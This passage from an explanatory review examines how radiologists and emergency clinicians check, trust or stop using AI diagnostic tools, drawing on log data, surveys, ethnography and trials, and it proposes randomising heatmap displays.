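A clear second scan is also weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong, because a clot can dissolve between scans. Even when the radiologist and the tool had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36.1% of follow-up scans. A new clot can also form between scans. The few patients who return may be unusual, perhaps because their symptoms persisted or their doctors still had doubts.

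Researchers therefore can't count an override as an error or assume that agreement was correct. If the radiologist and the tool both miss a small clot, the scan is counted among the 88% in which neither found one. Nobody recorded what the radiologists thought before they saw the alert, so the study also can't show whether a radiologist who agreed with a flag had relied on it.

Death rates don't settle the question either. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' figures, deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, a difference too large to be due to chance, though they describe mortality as roughly unchanged. The tool may not be the cause, because the Covid-19 pandemic began during the rollout and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

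### How often radiologists looked at the heatmap

The tool's log recorded when a radiologist moved the cursor over the flagged image, which included the heatmap. The median radiologist did this for 32% of notifications.

The share may be lower for views that could have affected the diagnosis. The researchers also divided radiologists into four groups by how often they hovered over the image before signing their report:

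| Average share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with flags |
|---:|---:|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

The researchers suggest that radiologists in the first group skip the alerts and trust their own judgment, while those in the last group look for reasons to reject the alerts. Radiologists might also disagree with an alert before they open its explanation, since some HIV clinicians said in interviews that they would open an explanation mainly when the tool contradicted them. The log doesn't show which happened.

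The log is also an imprecise record of attention. A radiologist can look at an image without hovering over it, or hover without reading it. The log records every hover as lasting one minute. It contains about 104,000 notifications for 148 radiologists, but the tool flagged only about 5,700 of the scans in the comparison, so many notifications must be repeats or concern something else.

The 32% figure is therefore only rough evidence that radiologists leave most heatmaps unexamined. If they do, an experiment that shows every participant a heatmap may overstate how much heatmaps help or harm in ordinary work.

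### False alarms and conditional trust

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, June 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national US practice. All had access to an FDA-cleared tool that overlays its findings on head CT scans when it detects possible bleeding.

| Statement, paraphrased | Radiologists who agreed, out of 65 |
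|---|---:|
| False alarms are rare enough to accept | 12 |
| I trust the tool when it agrees with me | 33 |
| I trust the tool when it contradicts my first impression | 2 |
| Frequent false alarms make me doubt my decisions | 20 |
| I feel legally exposed if I override the tool | 21 |
| I check a scan less carefully after a negative result | 4 |

Almost no respondents trusted the tool when it contradicted them, but nearly a third said that false alarms made them doubt themselves. One worried that the tool "could potentially 'frame' me". A tool can therefore unsettle clinicians even when they don't trust it.

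Even an accurate tool can produce more false alarms than true ones when the condition is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the tool finds 45 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 patients. It classifies about 95% of patients correctly, but about 48 of its 93 alarms are false. Radiologists in the survey blamed many false alarms on harmless calcium deposits and image artefacts. An overlay can help them find and dismiss these spots, but doing so still takes time, and 22 of the 65 said that reviewing false alarms took more time than the tool was worth.

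Four respondents, or 6% (95% confidence interval 2% to 15%), admitted checking less carefully after a negative result. Del Gaizo and colleagues caution that this behaviour was self-reported, not measured. The true share could easily be higher, because radiologists may be embarrassed to admit carelessness or may not notice it in themselves.

The grey indicator in the pulmonary embolism study could have had the same effect without the records showing it. A heatmap wouldn't help, because the tool displays one only when it finds a clot.

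### Checking a tool that gives no reasons

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists at a US teaching hospital for more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019. They documented over 1,000 cases in three departments, each with its own AI tool. One tool marked possible nodules on chest CT scans, another marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the third estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. None of the tools gave reasons for its results, which the radiologists looked at after forming their own opinion.

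In all three departments, the tool and the radiologist usually disagreed, which made the radiologist less certain. When they agreed, radiologists felt the same relief that clinicians describe in interviews. One said that when the tool also found no nodules, "it puts a big smile on my face".

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the tool's results. They zoomed in on each marked spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist examined three spots that he had not flagged, accepted two as nodules and rejected the third. Breast radiologists, who spent less than three minutes on an average patient, usually glanced at a marked area and dismissed it. Radiologists estimating bone age couldn't tell which bones the tool had based its estimate on. One thought the tool was inaccurate, then wondered, "maybe I was off".

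This fits the theory that people check advice when checking is easy. A mark on a CT scan shows a radiologist where to look for more evidence, whereas a single number for bone age does not. But the departments also differed in their tasks, time pressure and opinions of the tools, so the study can't isolate the cause.

Observation also can't show whether the clinician or the tool was right. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague later judged the area harmless. The tool may have been right, but only the patient's health over the following years could confirm that.

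Months of observation revealed habits that would not show up in a single experimental session. When the lung tool failed to load, one radiologist set the case aside and phoned a technician for the results. She said she always wanted to go back to the tool because it occasionally found something real. Breast radiologists had learned the opposite habit after years of seeing marks from their tool that they considered useless.

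### Tools left unopened

Some clinicians stop opening a tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a system built on language models that supports emergency doctors at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel. The study followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30%.

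Each extra hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, but the department may also have been busier later in the shift. Fading novelty could partly explain the decline over the four weeks.

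SHAKED gives reasons for at least some of its alerts. Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026) describes a young woman with a suspected stroke. The alert included a complex dental procedure from two weeks earlier, which a doctor could check in her record. A specialist then diagnosed a gum inflammation.

The study can't show whether such reasons affected how doctors used the tool, because it compared doctors who had SHAKED with doctors who didn't. It was also observational, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), so other differences between the units could have influenced the results. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. According to Technion UK, the developers say SHAKED has cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour.

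*Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomised trial of a different kind of assistant, which summarises patients' records. The trial, at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the assistant with usual care among 284 outpatient clinicians. The assistant makes no diagnosis or treatment recommendation, so it had none to explain, and the trial did not compare different displays.

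Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that clinicians used only 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries. Use fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. Yet clinicians with the assistant reported less burnout and a workload 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale. These ratings may partly reflect expectations, because everyone knew whether they had the assistant.

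Yesil Science attributes the low use to distrust, citing the 57.1% of users who raised concerns about inaccuracy or other limitations. But clinicians may not have needed summaries for patients they knew well, and two-thirds still used the assistant at least once in the final month.

The lower workload may not extend to tools that give recommendations. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the evidence on imaging and decision-support tools as very low certainty. It cites one study of image-reading software and one of sepsis alerts in which the tool added to clinicians' workload.

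### Randomising the display

Researchers can run randomised trials during ordinary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports such a trial of a language-model tool in 16 primary care facilities in Kenya. A hospital could test explanations in a similar way by randomly assigning shifts to have the heatmap on or off.

Independent specialists would then need to re-read a sample of the scans to establish the right answers. The sample should include scans in which neither the radiologist nor the tool found anything, because both may have missed an abnormality.

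Such a trial could include far more AI errors than most experiments do. The pulmonary embolism tool flagged about 5,700 scans. If one flag in ten was wrong, researchers could study how radiologists responded to about 570 errors. By comparison, each neurosurgeon in the glioma experiment saw three wrong predictions.
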